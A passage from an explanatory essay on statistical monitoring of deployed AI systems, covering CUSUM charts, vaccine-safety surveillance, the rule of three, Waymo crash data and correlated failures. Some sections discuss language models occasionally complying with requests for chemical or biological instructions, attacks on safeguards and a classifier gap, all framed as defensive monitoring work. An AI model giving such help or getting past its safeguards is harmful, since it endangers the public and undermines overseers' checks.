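The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, h. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average time between false alarms is at least e^h days. If the clinics want false alarms to be at least 1,000 days apart on average, they can set h to ln 1000, or 6.91. The true average here is several times longer than 1,000 days, so they could simulate the chart to find a lower threshold that still meets their target and shorten the delay by several days.

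After the misses double to 2 a day, the total rises on average by 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.386 a day. This is the information gained per day about which of the two rates is the true one. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the daily gain, 6.91/0.386, or about 18 days. The same threshold gives much longer delays when failures are rarer or traffic is lighter:

| | Misses a day, before and after | Gain per day | Average delay | Extra missed emergencies |
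|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinics | 1, then 2 | 0.386 | 18 days | 18 |
| Failures ten times rarer | 0.1, then 0.2 | 0.0386 | 180 days | 18 |
| A clinic with 100 messages a day | 0.01, then 0.02 | 0.00386 | 1,800 days | 18 |

The last column is the same in every row because detection depends on the number of failures recorded. The chart needs about 36 misses to detect a doubling of the miss rate, and 18 of those would have happened without the doubling. A hundred small clinics that pooled their counts would detect the change in 18 days, while a single clinic would take nearly five years. At this threshold, the single clinic's false alarms would also be about a hundred times further apart than the pooled group's, so it could reasonably choose a lower threshold. But it expects only one miss every 100 days, which is too few for the chart to be much use at any threshold.

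The 18 days also depend on fairly strong assumptions. The chart is designed to detect a doubling. If the rate rises only to 1.4 a day, the total doesn't tend to climb, and the alarm sounds only after a chance run of bad days, which typically takes months. The 18 days also assume that the clinics know the healthy rate well. If the AI had been missing 1.2 a day from the start, false alarms would come roughly ten times as often. Misses that share a cause, and so arrive in clusters, also produce more false alarms than the formula predicts. Finally, the count has to be complete. If hospital records take six weeks to arrive, the delay is closer to 60 days than 18.

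### Vaccine safety monitoring

Health agencies have relied on sequential tests like these for about twenty years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a group of healthcare organisations run the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which covers more than nine million people. Its staff compare weekly counts of specified illnesses after vaccination with the expected counts.

Davis (2013) recounts in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that they began with the SPRT, which could give opposite answers about the same vaccine depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. The clinics could run into the same problem. Suppose the AI misses 36 emergencies in 30 days, when the clinics expected 30. The log likelihood ratio for a 20% rise is 36 ln 1.2 − 6, or 0.56, which slightly favours a rise. For a doubling it is 36 ln 2 − 30, or −5.05, which strongly favours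 no change. Both calculations are correct, but a manager who saw only the second would conclude that the miss rate had not risen.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this with the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which uses whatever rate best fits the data so far. For c observed events and μ expected ones, it calculates

LLR = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

if c is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. At each look, staff compare the result with a critical value that they worked out before surveillance began. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* lists what goes into that value, including the accepted chance of a false alarm, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each one.

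One real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV), which US regulators licensed in 2005. A federal advisory committee preferred it to two separate injections. In 2007 the Datalink team began weekly checks for six outcomes, with a threshold meant to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over several years. After about 43,000 doses, they had a signal that seizures caused by fever were roughly twice as common 7 to 10 days after the combined vaccine as after the separate injections.

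*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* confirmed the signal with about twice as many doses. The relative risk was 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses. At that rate, the first 43,000 doses would have caused about 18 additional seizures. The clinics' chart would also need 18 additional misses to detect a doubling. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests how much harm a good monitor may have to observe before it can detect a doubling.

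In February 2008 the committee dropped its preference for the combined injection but did not withdraw the vaccine, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (2008), which mentions both the limited supply and the availability of alternatives. Such seizures generally do no lasting harm, and the diseases are worse, so the combined vaccine was still far better than none, but it no longer had an advantage over two separate injections.

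Monitoring can also support keeping a product in use. When a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, followed a new meningitis vaccine in 2005, weekly Datalink figures showed no increase in the syndrome, and vaccination continued. In a retrospective test on about eight million insured people, MaxSPRT detected four of five known drug risks and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*.

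The method does raise false alarms. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the vaccine maker Pfizer, describes an early fivefold signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a shingles vaccine. The signal did not last. Early recipients of a vaccine often have a higher risk of illness to begin with, just as the first patients to use a new messaging service may be unusually ill.

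Poor data quality has caused as much trouble as chance. In one of the Datalink's first trials, a safer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, which Davis attributes mostly to health plans having become better at recording seizures. Some later studies waited 12 weeks before analysing each batch to let late records arrive. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume data do not change after being tested. If a hospital later revised a diagnosis, the clinics would have to correct a total that might already have set off an alarm.

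### Methods that assume less

The clinics may not know how misses are distributed even when the AI is healthy. An e-process needs fewer assumptions, and is easiest to understand as a bet. The clinics start with £1 and bet every day against the claim that the AI misses at most one emergency a day. They choose stakes that are fair or unfavourable to them if the claim is true, so they can't expect to make money unless it is false. If M_t is the money they have on day t, Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives

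P(M_t ever reaches c × M₀) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm sounds when the money reaches £20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the clinics check. The SPRT's likelihood ratio is one such bet, which multiplies the money by 2^x/e on a day with x misses. Other bets are valid even when nobody knows the data's distribution, as long as each observation has a fixed minimum and maximum.

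Over a long healthy period, the bettor loses most of their money, just as the SPRT's total falls. One remedy is to start a new bet every day and raise the alarm when any of them succeeds. This guarantees a long average gap between false alarms instead of a small chance of ever raising one. The new guarantee is usually more useful for a system that will run for years.

A confidence sequence is a range for the true failure rate that has, say, a 95% chance of being right at every moment at once. An ordinary confidence interval has that chance only at a single moment chosen in advance, so the sequence has to be wider. Podkopaev and Ramdas built the first monitor of this kind for deployed models. It sounds an alarm when

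L_t > U₀ + ε

where L_t is the lower end of the range for the failure rate since deployment, U₀ an upper bound on the rate before deployment, and ε the increase that the organisation will tolerate. They aimed to ignore changes in the data that do no harm. When they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 percentage points they allowed, although people would probably find that the least troublesome distortion.

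L_t is based on the average failure rate since deployment, so this monitor is slow to detect a change in an old system. If the clinics' AI missed one emergency a day for a year and then two a day, its average would take another year to reach 1.5 a day. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method designed to detect the change itself, which it does sooner when the failure rate increases more.

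In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on how surprising each new case is, given the model's prediction. Their monitor adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when adjusting no longer works. On three tabular datasets with an artificial change in the relationship between inputs and answers, it needed less than a third as many cases to detect the change as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. On medical spending data, for example, it needed about 115 cases instead of roughly 500. With versions of both methods built to limit how often false alarms occur, the advantage fell to about a quarter on one dataset and disappeared on another.

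True answers are expensive to collect, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few of them with labels from another AI. The method estimates the failure rate from the AI's labels, then corrects the estimate by the average error of those labels on cases where the true answer is also known. The clinics could do the same with a second AI's verdicts and a sample that nurses had checked. In a test on a question-answering model, the questions became harder at step 200 and the average failure rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using true answers alone. With better labels it came at around step 450, still about 170 steps after the failure rate had passed the limit.

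If an AI does the judging, an alarm may mean that the judge has changed rather than the monitored system. Li therefore has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes to the monitored system cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them must come from the judge. This check correctly identified the judge as the source in all 60 runs where its version had changed, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt had made it harsher.

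None of these experiments involved failures as rare as one in 10,000, and in most of them the researchers created the change themselves. The clinics could reasonably use a CUSUM chart for missed emergencies, where a simple model of the counts is plausible, and keep the newer methods for more frequent events, such as nurses moving a message to the other pile.

### Watching many indicators at once

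Twenty charts that each raise a false alarm every 1,000 days will together raise one about every 50 days. The clinics could easily have that many, with separate charts for languages, age groups and sites. After a few months of investigating false alarms, staff may stop taking any alarm seriously.

Watching only the total is worse, because it would never reveal a change like the earlier update, which raised misses in Spanish fivefold but left the overall count the same. In an experiment by Li where quality fell slightly on one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, while one that tracked the overall average never did.

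The simplest correction is to raise each chart's threshold from ln 1000 to ln 20,000, or 9.9, which keeps false alarms from all 20 charts together about 1,000 days apart. Detecting a doubling then takes 26 days instead of 18, a small added delay for watching 20 things instead of one. A chart of Spanish misses designed to detect a fivefold rise would find the update's damage in about 24 days. The clinics can also divide the allowed false alarms unequally among the charts, with a lower threshold for missed heart attacks than for slow replies.

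When an organisation runs many monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend controlling the share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of having any false alarms. The e-BH procedure does this by ranking the indicators by how much money their bets have made. With 20 indicators and a tolerated false share of 10%, a single indicator must turn £1 into £200 to raise an alarm, but four can raise alarms together if each reaches £50. This suits alarms that send a nurse to read some messages better than alarms that trigger withdrawal, where one false alarm in ten could mean giving up a good system.

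Davis warns against letting the list grow. Researchers who see a signal want to break it down by sex, age and illness, but each request makes the weekly data slower and more expensive to produce. The vaccine team kept to 5 to 10 variables and left the detailed questions for a separate study. The clinics could similarly chart only the groups for which they would act differently.

### Moving the threshold after an alarm

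When an alarm sounds, somebody usually has an explanation. Suppose the AI's misses reach 17 per 100,000, above the limit of 15. The manager who bought it points to a flu outbreak and proposes a limit of 20. Two months later the rate is 22, the explanation is that two new nurses are still in training, and the limit is raised to 25. Each explanation may be true, but a threshold that moves whenever the data reach it will never force anyone to act. The calculated time between false alarms also no longer holds, because it depends on the clinics having chosen the threshold without seeing the data.

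The usual reply is precommitment. Before deployment, the clinics write down the threshold, how they will count misses and what they will do when the alarm sounds, and give a dated copy to someone outside the organisation. They can change the threshold later, but only for data they have not yet seen and only with the agreement of someone who has no stake in the AI. Vaccine researchers mostly work this way. Of the 18 studies Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 15 used a threshold fixed in advance.

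Clinics that commit to a rule in advance can end up bound to a bad one. In the bad winter described earlier, a promise to switch the AI off automatically at the limit would cause deaths. A safer commitment is to compare the AI with the nurses promptly, and to go back to the nurses by a fixed date unless somebody independent gives written reasons for keeping the AI. An absolute limit should have no such exception.

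Even when the threshold stays fixed, people can also change what counts toward it. If the clinics haven't defined a missed emergency precisely, a reviewer under pressure can decide that a patient who collapsed two days after writing had a new illness, and leave the case out of the count. A written definition helps, as does giving the decision to reviewers who don't know how close the total is to the threshold.

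The hardest limit to overcome is that an organisation can usually release itself from its own promise, as Anthropic could replace its table of conditions with a less exact paragraph. If an outsider keeps a dated copy, people can see that the promise has changed. To prevent the change, the outsider needs some power over the deployment, such as a contract that lets the clinics' patients or funders insist on the original terms.

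## Monitoring failures too rare to count

The clinics' CUSUM chart needs about 36 missed emergencies to detect a doubling of the AI's miss rate. Deaths are much rarer, so the clinics may have none to chart. Suppose they decide that the AI must not lead to more than one death per million messages, and several months pass without a death. They need to know how strong that evidence is that the AI is within the limit.

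If every message has the same small probability p of leading to a death, the chance of handling n messages without any is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to one death per million, the clinics need 3 million messages without a death, which takes 300 days at 10,000 a day. For one per ten million, they need 3,000 days, or more than eight years. If one death occurs, the one-per-million bound requires 4.7 million messages instead of 3 million.

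An AI with half the tolerated death rate would probably fail this test, since it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million messages without a death. Very bad systems can be detected much sooner. An AI that led to ten deaths per million messages would have about a 5% chance of getting through its first month without one. A first month without a death is therefore good evidence that the rate isn't that high, but weak evidence that it is acceptable.

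The rule also assumes that the death rate stays the same. Suppose the supplier installs a new version after 270 days. On day 300, the clinics can still say that the average rate over the whole period was probably no higher than one per million. But the new version has handled only 300,000 messages, so its bound is ten per million. The clinics can count the earlier 270 days as evidence of the new version's safety only if they have some other reason to think it is no worse than the old one. Over eight years the supplier would install many updates, and the patients, their drugs and the way they write would change too.

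### How far driverless cars would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles that driverless cars would need, with 95% confidence throughout:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
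|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. They also warned that the standard set by human drivers was changing, since the death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. At that pace, it would drop by about another quarter during those 12.5 years.

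That estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is enough to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers, and even crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these more serious crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. There are still too few miles to compare some rarer types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, and chance could explain the difference.

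Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with none would barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars do better. If Waymo's cars were involved in 80% fewer deaths, it would take about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that their rate is lower than the national one. At their recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, they could reach that distance in a year and a half. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, though, so a fair test would need a local rate and probably a different distance.

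### Near misses and what they predict

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI might put a message about a heart attack in the low-priority pile, for example, where a nurse happens to read it in time. Near misses are more common than deaths, so the clinics can count them sooner. They can do the same with missed emergencies, most of which don't kill anyone, and estimate deaths from them:

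death rate = rate of missed emergencies × share of missed emergencies that end in death

The AI misses 10 emergencies per 100,000 messages, so the clinics stay within one death per million messages if at most 1 in 100 of those misses is fatal. They can measure the miss rate within weeks, but the share of misses that are fatal is much harder to measure. By the rule of three, they would need 300 missed emergencies without a death to show that this share was below 1 in 100. At about one miss a day, that would take 300 days, as long as counting deaths directly. Counting precursors saves time only if the clinics can estimate the fatal share from another source, such as hospital research on patients who were treated several hours late.

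The share of crashes that are serious can be badly wrong when it is borrowed from a different kind of driver. Among human drivers in Waymo's areas, about 1 injury crash in 18 is serious. Applying that share to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones, more than three times the actual number. This error overstated the danger, but another system could just as easily have fewer minor crashes and a larger share of deadly ones, and a borrowed share would then understate the danger.

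Very minor events are even less useful, because a company could halve their number without preventing a single death. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

For years, people also judged driverless cars by their disengagements, meaning the times a test car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Dividing by miles driven changed how the companies ranked. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the number of disengagements varied more than chance alone would produce. After allowing for that, the researchers could not distinguish the fall from no change. Even a clear fall would not have shown that crashes were becoming rarer, because test drivers might have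 become slower to take over.

The clinics should therefore test a precursor before they rely on it. If missed emergencies predict deaths, clinics that miss more of them should also have more intensive care admissions, which are common enough to count. Because a bad winter could raise both numbers, the clinics should also check that a change that reduces missed emergencies reduces those admissions. When a patient dies, the clinics should trace the case backwards. If the AI correctly marked the message as urgent but the nurse rang an old telephone number, counting missed emergencies would not have warned the clinics.

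### Forecasting from the worst results so far

An AI model's answers to the same request vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request nine hundred times may comply the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to forecast failures they had not yet seen. They measured how likely each question was to produce a bad answer, then used the highest probabilities to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger set would be to produce one.

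Suppose the clinics run 1,000 old messages about emergencies through the AI many times each. The AI puts the worst 1 in 100 in the low-priority pile at least once in 1,000 tries (a probability of 10⁻³), and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least once in 100 tries (10⁻²). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 3 to 2, when the number of messages grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the AI would put the worst message in 10,000 in the wrong pile about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time.

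Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a line like this for many kinds of data, but only far enough into the tail.

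To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

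Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. Newer models have replaced those in the study, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

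The method assumes that future questions will be like past ones. That would not hold for an attacker who learns from each refusal, or for a new group of patients. If none of the 1,000 messages mentions a newly approved drug, their scores can't be used to predict bad answers about its side effects. The researchers also never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The method is probably most useful for monitoring during deployment. The clinics could score a fresh sample every week, track the highest probability, and forecast how much longer the AI can run at low risk.

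### Replaying real messages

In a replay, an organisation runs recorded requests through a model without acting on the answers. Before the clinics install a new version, they could replay last year's 3.65 million messages over a weekend. This partly solves the problem of updates, because the new version starts with a year of exposure instead of none.

The clinics can also learn much faster by testing the AI on the messages where a miss could be fatal. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 comes from someone who will die without help within the hour. If the clinics replay 300 of these messages and the AI marks every one as urgent, the rule of three puts its miss rate among them below 1 in 100. Across all messages, that is below one miss per million, which matches the bound from 300 days of operation, provided that no other kind of message can lead to a death. Pan and colleagues describe a related practice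 called accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately add errors, attacks or faulty tools. This can reveal new kinds of failure, but engineers can't estimate a failure rate from it unless they know how often such conditions occur in ordinary use.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one with the Waymo system in place of one driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about deaths that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the records included no such crashes.

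Old messages have the same weakness, and they include only the replies that patients wrote to the old system. If the new AI asks a different question, somebody has to invent the patient's answer. The supplier also must not train on the replayed messages, because a perfect score might then show only that the AI has memorised them.

### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use anything the clinics knew before they started counting. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply those for deaths. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues developed in an early form in 2011, requires only the assessor's confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some low value, ε.

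The method then assumes the worst about everything the assessor left out. If the statement is true, the rate is exactly ε. If it is false, the rate is only just above the tolerated rate, T, where a clean record has the most trouble exposing it. After n uses without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within T is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Tn)]

Suppose the clinics tolerate one death per ten million messages and are 90% confident, from replays and other tests, that the rate is no higher than one per 100 million. They reach 95% confidence that the rate is tolerable after 8.3 million messages without a death, which takes 830 days instead of 3,000. If they start only 50% confident, it takes about 3,270 days, so the earlier evidence saves them no time. If they start 95% confident, they meet the target before the AI handles any messages.

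The result is therefore conservative only about what the assessor left unstated, so if the 90% was too optimistic, the 830-day figure is too. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in 2020, starting from Kalra and Paddock's questions. They found a substantial advantage when the car's design justified strong expectations of safety before road testing. Such expectations are harder to defend for a language model, because its developers can't trace most of its answers to a design decision.

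### Pooling incidents across organisations

Fifty similar groups of clinics would together handle 30 million messages in 60 days, instead of the eight years that one group would need. But pooled records usually miss some failures. If only a share r of deaths reaches the register, a clean record gives a bound of

p ≈ 3/(rn)

When one death in ten is reported, 30 million messages without a reported death show only that the death rate is below one per million messages. To calculate this limit, the clinics would have to know r, the fraction of deaths that are reported. They can't learn r from an empty register, which looks the same whether nobody died or nobody reported the deaths. Legal duties to report can raise r but don't reveal its value.

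Organisations share little of this information. Rao and colleagues list the lack of incident sharing among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring. Existing registers often record failures but not how much the systems were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to account for use in the case of driverless cars. It divides incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The comparison suggests that incidents increased because the cars drove more, but neither trend was statistically significant.

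The rate is hard to interpret because the incidents come from several places but the miles come only from California. Waymo's driverless cars alone covered about 50 million miles in three states from 2021 to 2024. The database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

The US government's crash register has similar problems, even though reporting is compulsory. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then excluded about a quarter of the remaining crashes for reasons such as the automation being off. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the final 736 crashes to the police. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough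 for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

An incident report can still be useful even when nobody knows how much the AI was used. If one clinic describes how its AI mistook a stroke for a migraine, every other clinic can test its own AI on similar messages right away. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes but not to estimate rates. They want registers to publish how many systems are in use and for how many hours or tool calls, which would make it possible to calculate rates.

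### Harms that must not happen even once

Some harms, such as an AI model helping somebody start a pandemic, are so severe that a single case would be intolerable. Counting cases is useless for monitoring these harms. The rule of three applies to years as well as messages, so after one year without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is three a year. After ten years, it is still about one every three years. The first catastrophe would presumably end the deployment, so the count would be zero at every review before then, whether the risk was small or large.

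The decision has to rest instead on the conditions that prevent the harm, which an organisation can monitor. In the simple model of risk used earlier, harm requires an AI model capable of it, an attempt, and a failure of the safeguards. A developer can test whether each new AI model could give a novice useful help with a pathogen. It can also pay people to attack the safeguards, and run known dangerous requests through the safeguards every day to check that they still work. Such a daily check might have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier much sooner, if the requests had covered what the classifier was missing.

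Attacks on safeguards are common enough to count, but estimating a low success rate takes many attempts. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. Even a much lower rate can be a problem for a popular model. If 1 attempt in 100,000 succeeded, 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Jones and colleagues also found in their tests that the overall risk could be high even though no single question was likely to work.

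Sometimes an organisation can remove the possibility of a failure. If the clinics' AI must never change a prescription, the clinics can deny it access to the prescribing system. Then, instead of estimating a failure rate, they only have to confirm every day, and after every update, that the AI still has no access, including indirect access such as through a tool that writes to the same database. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend that an independent control, which the AI can't switch off or alter, should check the AI's actions before they take effect.

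Critics can fairly say that all this returns the decision to expert judgement, which monitoring was supposed to replace with evidence. Counting incidents cannot establish the probability that a model would help cause a pandemic. Experts may disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand, and those who work for the developer have a reason to prefer lower estimates.

But counting failures always required judgement too. Somebody had to decide that one death per million was tolerable and that next year's messages would be similar enough to last year's. The claims that experts have to judge can also be much narrower than "the model is safe", such as whether a safeguard stopped a particular attack, which is a matter of fact. Two assessors who disagree about the total risk can then find out which part of the argument they disagree on.

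Assessors can also build a track record by recording predictions before each new model is evaluated, such as how it will score on a test of dangerous knowledge and how many hours a hired team will need to get past its safeguards. The judgments of assessors who are repeatedly wrong should carry less weight. A good record is better evidence, though not proof, that someone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe than seniority or confidence is.

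When the assessors still can't agree that the safeguards are strong enough, the developer can restrict the dangerous capability to people it has checked, such as biologists at known laboratories. Some legitimate researchers will lose useful help, and their refused requests, unlike the catastrophe, are common enough to count.

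## Monitoring failures that happen together

The CUSUM chart and the rule of three work properly only if failures are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Failures of AI systems often aren't independent. When a nurse misreads a message, her colleagues may well read a similar one correctly. But every copy of an AI model is identical, so if the AI mistakes "my arm feels heavy" for a sports injury, it will probably do so whenever a patient writes it, in every clinic that uses the system.

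Copies of an AI system change together when a supplier sends one update to all its customers. Products that seem unrelated may depend on the same company's model and stop working when that company's servers do. A heatwave can affect every copy in the same week. An AI monitor built from a model similar to the one it checks may overlook the same messages.

Failures with a shared cause can happen at different times. If every copy of a system has the same defect but patients trigger it at different times, the misses look like unrelated accidents. The misses happen together when one event triggers the defect in every copy.

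### What batches do to the tripwires

Suppose the clinics' AI misses one emergency a day on average. If the misses are independent, the daily count has a variance of 1. Now suppose that the misses come in batches of ten, and that a batch arrives once every ten days on average. The mean is still one a day, but the variance is

Var = ν × E[K²]

where ν is the average number of batches a day, K the number of misses in a batch, and E[K²] the average of K squared. Here it is 0.1 × 100, or 10. Because the formula squares the batch size, rare large batches matter most. A batch of 100 every 100 days would give the same mean and a variance of 100.

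| | Independent misses | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average misses a day | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the daily count | 1 | 10 |
| Ten-day blocks with more than 15 misses | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| Average time between false alarms on the CUSUM chart | Over 1,000 days | About 34 days |
| Chance of ten days without a miss | 1 in 22,000 | More than 1 in 3 |

On the CUSUM chart, a batch of ten adds 10 × 0.693 − 1, or about 5.9, to the total, which then falls by 1 on each day without a miss. One batch doesn't reach the threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, but a second batch within five days does. The clinics would therefore get a false alarm about once a month.

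These alarms are false only in the sense that the average rate hasn't changed. Ten misses in a day probably have a common cause, and the clinics should try to find it. They could add a tripwire for any day with six or more misses. If misses were independent and averaged one a day, it would go off less than once in four years. The clinics should count each miss on the date of the patient's message, because otherwise a hospital that sent a month's records together would make misses from different days look like they happened at once.

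The clinics can check whether misses come in batches by dividing the variance of their counts by the mean. The ratio is about 1 if misses are independent. When Pan and colleagues did this for driverless test cars leaving autonomous mode, after allowing for mileage and trends, the ratio ranged from 1.09 for Cruise to 2.99 for Pony AI. A ratio of 3 makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide as it would be for independent events. A high ratio doesn't show the cause, which could be a bad month, a change in the fleet or a different mix of routes.

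### When a quiet period proves little

A record without misses is also weaker evidence when misses come in batches. After 30 days and 300,000 messages without a miss, the rule of three puts the AI's miss rate below 1 per 100,000 messages. But if misses come in batches of ten, 30 days without a batch shows only that batches probably arrive less than once every ten days. That allows up to 10 misses per 100,000 messages, ten times the first limit.

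Pooling records from many users doesn't solve this. In 60 days, fifty groups of clinics that share an AI would experience only two months of weather and perhaps two updates. If the supplier has released 20 updates and none has caused harm, up to about 14% of its updates could still be harmful. More messages would help establish that each past update was harmless, but we would need more updates to learn much about the next one.

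### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road.

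The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Even if all of them had been on duty and ignored every other city, they could have helped only about one car in eleven at a time.

People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to a summary of a March 2026 hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

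Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo says the cars performed well at first, but requests overwhelmed its staff in the evening. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline, so the city's way of warning Waymo became unreliable at the same time as the cars.

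At a regulator's hearing in January, Waymo refused to disclose the number of stoppages, claiming it was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company. In March, it still would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large an outage the service could handle.

Waymo said its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Those outages were weak evidence that the checks would work in a large one, since presumably none had led hundreds of cars to request help at once.

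ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that, during a regional outage, Waymo can now tell its whole fleet to cross unlit junctions without asking for help. This should prevent the backlog, but only another outage of that size, or a convincing simulation of one, would test it properly. The change also creates a new shared cause of failure, because a mistaken instruction would reach every car.

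### School buses and an incomplete fix

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The new software could treat a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on while the stop sign on the side of the bus was still out. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. All 3,067 cars in the recall had the defect.

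The failures appeared gradually because a car still had to meet a bus in circumstances that triggered one. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 1.5 illegal passes a week, according to Community Impact (2025).

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event that the company attributes to this defect on 22 September, but Waymo recognised what it was only later. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Outsiders made the problem public. A news report about a car in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the Atlanta case also prompted Austin's schools to search their bus footage. They eventually found 20 passes since August.

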